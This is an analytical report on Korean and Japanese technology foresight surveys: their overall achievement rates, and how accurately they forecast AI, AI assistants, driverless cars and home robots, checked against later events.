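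Japan has checked its surveys more often, and the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research organization, has analyzed the results. In *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), it put the overall rate for Japan's first five surveys at about 70%, including partial cases. This is close to the Korean figure, but the rates for full achievement twenty years after each survey look very different:

| Japanese survey | Achieved | Partly achieved | Not achieved |
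|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The institute attributes part of the pattern to a change in topics. Later surveys included more forecasts about the wide use of a technology. Wide use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so evaluators often chose "partly achieved".

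Korea's 42% for full achievement is well above any of these figures. The Korean experts may have chosen easier technologies, many of which already existed abroad or soon would, and the Korean evaluators may have been more generous. KISTEP also judged only technologies that were already due, whereas Japan's forecasts reached thirty years ahead, so some of its topics were probably not yet due. The two rates are therefore a poor basis for judging which country's experts forecast better.

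A later Japanese check, described by the same institute in *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022), again gave a figure of about 70%, this time for 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys. Staff first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then asked experts about the unclear cases, and finally had specialists review the verdicts. The topics included 147 from the fifth survey that the previous check had judged not achieved, and any that had since been achieved counted as successes, however late they were.

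KISTEP does not appear to have published a similar check since 2010. It could learn a good deal from one now, because the forecast dates have passed for all 519 technologies that the fourth survey's panel expected by 2022. Their wording is more exact than that of the technologies in the first two surveys, and evaluators could test the realization and general-use times separately.

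## How artificial intelligence and information technology were forecast

In the first survey, information technology meant mainly chips, displays and networks. According to *제1회 과학기술예측조사(1995∼2015)*, the field of information, electronics and communications had 125 of the 1,174 items, and 278 experts answered questions about it. About a quarter of them (26.3%) worked for companies, compared with 11.2% in biotechnology. These are the ten items they rated most important:

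| Item | Expected in Korea |
|---|---|
| 256-megabit memory chip in practical use | 1998 |
| High-frequency chips for mobile phones | 1999 |
| Compression of digital video, including high-definition television | 2000 |
| Multimedia services with sound, pictures and video | 2000 |
| Chip set for high-definition television | 2000 |
| Flat color display of at least 25 inches that can hang on a wall | 2000 |
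| Widespread use of a tiny wireless device combining television, telephone and computer | 2001 |
| Memory chip of at least one gigabit | 2002 |
| High-speed services over a new digital telephone network (broadband ISDN) | 2002 |
| Computer with speech recognition and speech synthesis | 2004 |

Korea was closer to the leading countries in this field than in most others. The panel expected it to lag by two years or less on 54 of the 125 items (43%), compared with 17% of items in the survey as a whole. The experts saw technical difficulty as the main obstacle for every item except the 256-megabit chip, for which they were more concerned about money.

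The 1994 panel correctly forecast the portable device but got its date wrong. According to the science ministry's 2017 book on the fifth survey, most Koreans still used ordinary mobile phones in 2007 and few had heard of smartphones. The book uses the smartphone as its example of a surprise, although the 1994 panel had foreseen that kind of device.

### Intelligent machines in 1994

Of the ten items, the speaking and listening computer was the closest to artificial intelligence (AI) and had the latest date. A more ambitious item in the same field described scientists explaining human memory, recognition and learning well enough to build models that computer engineers could use. More than 80% of respondents saw technical difficulty as an obstacle to this. A third item, a "neurocomputer" with a new logical structure based on higher brain functions, appeared under biotechnology.

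The last two items were based on the assumption that engineers would learn about intelligence from the brain and then copy it. Engineers built modern AI by training artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, on large amounts of data, without first explaining human memory.

The machinery field had more modest versions of the same idea, which needed a machine to do only one job well. Its panel expected factories to inspect complicated products such as cars and video recorders by automatic pattern recognition in 2003, and to have an "intelligent manufacturing system" in 2004.

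### The fourth survey spread AI across five fields

By the fourth survey, information, electronics and communications had become the smallest of the eight fields, with 55 of the 652 technologies. Choi and Choi explain that KISTEP counted many uses of information technology, such as biosensors, under the fields that would apply them rather than under information technology.

The same rule scattered AI. The full list in *제4회 과학기술예측조사* contains at least eleven related items, of which only four are in the information field:

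| Field | AI-related items |
|---|---|
| Information, electronics and communications | Automatic interpretation and dialogue; speech recognition that is at least 95% accurate for any speaker; robots that communicate and work together; an intelligent computer using neural networks and fuzzy inference (reasoning with degrees of truth) |
| Machinery, manufacturing and aerospace | A factory robot that understands speech and gestures; a two-legged housework robot with five-fingered hands; a self-driving car |
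| Life sciences and medicine | A neurocomputer made from dense neural chips; an "artificial intelligence" eye |
| Agriculture, forestry and fisheries | A farming robot with AI |
| Cities, construction and transport | A construction robot with AI |

Most of the survey's AI-related items were therefore outside the information field. The neurocomputer was still listed under the life sciences, 17 years after the first survey. Only the descriptions of the two robots and the eye use the Korean term for artificial intelligence. The English abbreviation "AI" appears in an item on livestock, where it stands for avian influenza.

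KISTEP linked technologies to social trends, and these links indicate what it thought the technologies were for. It listed the factory, housework, farming and construction robots under low birth rates and aging, presumably because they could make up for a shortage of workers. It also listed the housework robot under changes in the family and improvements in women's status, and automatic interpretation under world trade, the movement of workers and cultural exchange.

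According to Choi and Choi, the panel expected information technologies to arrive sooner than those in any other field, in 2019 on average, two years ahead of the average for the whole list. The panel put Korea above 80% of the leading country's level in 18 technologies, nine of them in this field. The highest score, 90%, went to next-generation memory chips. Because the average date was so early, the forecasts for this field, like those for the rest of the list, provided little information about the 2030s.

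### AI becomes a trend of its own

In the fourth survey, the summary of the information technology trend mentioned digital networks, computing in everyday objects and unequal access to information, but not AI. In the fifth survey, "artificial intelligence and automation" was one of the 40 trends. The ministry's book groups robots, drones, intelligent transport and the human control of automated machines under this trend. The book also emphasizes a "fourth industrial revolution", in which intelligent machines raise productivity enough to change the structure of industry.

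The timing of the estimates probably contributed to the change. The panel estimated the tipping points a few months after the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul in March 2016. The book mentions the match as a reason deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks, became famous.

Eight of the 24 technologies with tipping points belong to AI, computing or their direct uses:

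| Threshold | World | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Immersive virtual and augmented reality makes up 11% of content for games and other interactive entertainment | 2020 | 2024 |
| Advanced smart factories make up 16% of all factories | 2020 | 2025 |
| 11% of homes use services that connect people, objects and data | 2021 | 2023 |
| Driverless cars make up 12% of new car sales | 2023 | 2028 |
| 16% of smartphone users have a personal AI assistant | 2024 | 2027 |
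| 8% of homes have an intelligent, networked robot | 2024 | 2028 |
| A major chip maker produces a first trial batch of chips that replace silicon | 2024 | 2026 |
| A weather service first uses quantum computing | 2025 | 2031 |

The "world" date is the year the panel expected the leading country to reach the threshold. Most respondents thought that country would be the United States (81.5% for AI assistants, 74.3% for driverless cars and 54.6% for home robots). Japan came second for home robots, with 35.4%. Only 1.5 to 3.2% chose China, which has since become one of the leading countries in all three technologies.

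The book also describes quantum computers, which use quantum effects to perform certain calculations much faster, as a step toward making AI available to the general public. But AI reached the public on conventional silicon chips.

### AI assistants: about right

The threshold for AI assistants applies to a personalized service that understands people and communicates in ordinary language. The book calls Siri, which Apple introduced in 2011, the first commercial service of this kind, though still an early version. If Siri counts, the United States had probably passed the 16% threshold before the panel answered.

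A stricter reading requires an assistant that can hold a real conversation on many subjects. Few people had one before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but use then grew so quickly that 2024 looks about right for the United States. Worldwide use probably reached the same level about a year later. The world has four to five billion smartphone users, so 16% is 640 to 800 million people, and OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. That figure includes some people who use ChatGPT only on a computer, but it leaves out many who use only rival assistants.

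Korea's date of 2027 has not yet come. Koreans also took up chatbots quickly, so the country has probably passed the threshold early.

The definition is careless. The book's summary and its chapter on "cognitive computing" both give a share of smartphone users, but the chapter then justifies the figure as a share of households. A family of four with one user would count fully toward the household share but only a quarter toward the share of users. The difference matters little now, but it could have moved the date by a year or more.

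The book predicted the order of events less accurately. It forecast that after the tipping point AI would assist doctors and lawyers, then take part in political and economic decisions, and only at the end converse on the wide range of topics that interest people. AI could instead converse on almost any topic near the beginning, and this was a major reason the assistants became popular.

### Driverless cars: far too early

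In the United States, 12% of new sales would be nearly two million driverless cars a year, and nothing close to this happened in 2023. In late 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but their fleets are tiny compared with yearly car sales.

The book's own figures should have raised doubts about the date. Its threshold was based on a market forecast in which sales of driverless cars would start at 8,000 in 2020 and grow by an average of 87% a year, reaching 95.4 million, or 75% of all sales, in 2035. At a steady 87%, sales would have been only about 52,000 in 2023, far less than 1% of the market, and would have reached a 12% share around 2032.

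The leading country could be somewhat ahead of the average, but a lead of nine years is hard to believe. The panel apparently estimated when the technology would be ready, although the question was about sales. A new kind of car takes time to become cheap, and carmakers need time to build factories for it.

It is also unclear how independent the cars had to be. The book forecast that driverless taxis would appear in some well-equipped areas at the tipping point, followed by full self-driving on highways, then on city streets and finally from door to door. Some cars counted at the tipping point would therefore still have needed a driver's help. If cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision count, the United States probably passed 12% before 2023. The forecast could be defended on that basis, but most people would not call such cars "driverless".

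Korea's forecast date of 2028 has not yet arrived. For the forecast to come true under the stricter definition, the car market would have to change very suddenly within two years.

The experts foresaw that the law would be a difficulty. When asked what the government should do first for driverless cars, they most often chose better rules (24.8%). For AI assistants they most often chose training specialists (41.2%), and for robots, developing the technology (31.3%). The book lists safety standards, insurance, recalls and protection from hackers among the tasks.

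### Home robots: too early, unless vacuum cleaners count

The 8% threshold is based on the assumption that half of all homes would eventually have an intelligent robot. The robot had to be connected to a network and offer active help such as conversation, information or housework.

The book's main examples were social robots. It described Pepper, a talking robot that the Japanese company SoftBank launched in 2014, as a great success, and mentioned Jibo, an American home robot. SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020, and Jibo's maker had closed by then. No country came near 8% with social robots in 2024, so the world date was too early.

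Robot vacuum cleaners are much more common, and many connect to the home network. They may well have reached 8% of American homes by 2024. Whether they qualify depends on how much intelligence the definition requires, which the book does not specify. The forecast date for Korea is 2028, the same as for driverless cars, and whether it proves right will also depend on the definition.

The panel had reason to expect demand from older people and people living alone. But phones and smart speakers, which are cheaper and have no moving parts to break, soon offered much of what a talking robot did, such as company, information and reminders. The book describes Amazon's smart speaker in its chapter on AI assistants but does not mention that such devices might take customers from the robots.

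### The sixth and seventh surveys

The sixth survey came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Ahn reports that 41 of the survey's 241 technologies (17%) belonged to a group called digital transformation, compared with 8% in the information field in the fourth survey. The two groups are defined differently, so the increase is only a rough sign of growing interest.

The survey again used tipping points for 15 groups of technologies, and the panel expected the United States to reach all of them first. For example, a system for responding to several disasters at once would reach its tipping point when a city of at least a million people had one. The panel expected this around 2029 in the United States and in 2032 or 2033 in Korea.

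Ahn's article covers earthquakes and space, and the AI-related items it describes are practical tools for these subjects. A public data platform would use AI and connected sensors to predict natural disasters and warn people. The panel expected it to work in the United States in 2022 and in Korea in 2025. The 2022 date was so close to the survey that it was hardly a long-range forecast. Remotely operated robots would drill under the sea and ice by 2030 abroad and by 2034 in Korea.

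Robots built into buildings to handle disasters and housework were forecast for 2028 or 2029 abroad and 2032 or 2033 in Korea. The fifth survey had forecast that intelligent robots would be spreading through homes by 2024. A robot that is part of a building is a different and harder project, which could explain the later dates, but the panel may also have become more cautious about housework.

The megatrends that Asia Business Daily reported for the seventh survey are the first to include AI in a heading. AI appeared in a few scattered items in the fourth survey, as one of 40 trends in the fifth, and in one of five main headings in the seventh. The heading was announced more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, so it reflects a change that was already widely visible.

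### Language models and the risks of AI

The fourth survey's 652 technologies do not include general-purpose language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, translate, program and answer questions. The nearest item, on automatic interpretation and dialogue, describes a statistical system with an accuracy of at least 90% and multilingual models built from a vast body of text.

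This is close to the method behind ChatGPT, but the item's purpose was much narrower. Nothing in it suggests that a system trained on language might also write computer programs or solve mathematical problems. The accuracy figure is of limited use because the item does not specify whether it measures correct words, correct sentences or successful conversations.

The fourth survey's list has no item on making AI safe or keeping it under human control. Its security items concern older problems, such as detecting malicious software and protecting data stored online. KISTEP linked a few technologies to social polarization, but none of them were robots or AI.

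The fifth survey's book discusses such concerns more openly. Its trends include the misuse of technology and fears of war with robots. According to the chapter on robots, they will replace workers faster as they become more intelligent, and the country must prepare for a shortage of jobs. The chapter on AI assistants includes a forecast that the gap between rich and poor will widen if only some people can afford them, and a recommendation for research and public debate about the dangers of AI. The chapter on driverless cars covers the choice between protecting the driver and protecting a pedestrian when an accident is unavoidable.

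The warnings are brief and appear alongside recommendations to develop and spread the same technologies faster. For example, the chapter on AI assistants recommends relaxing medical and privacy laws that restrict the use of data. That trade-off may be sensible in some cases, but the book does not explain how the government should weigh the benefits against the dangers.

The sources cover only part of the other three lists. The 1994 article gives only highlights from each field, the ministry's book covers 24 of the fifth survey's 267 technologies, and Ahn discusses a small part of the sixth survey. Any of the full lists could include an item on AI safety, and the sixth could include one on language models, which researchers were already developing quickly by 2021.
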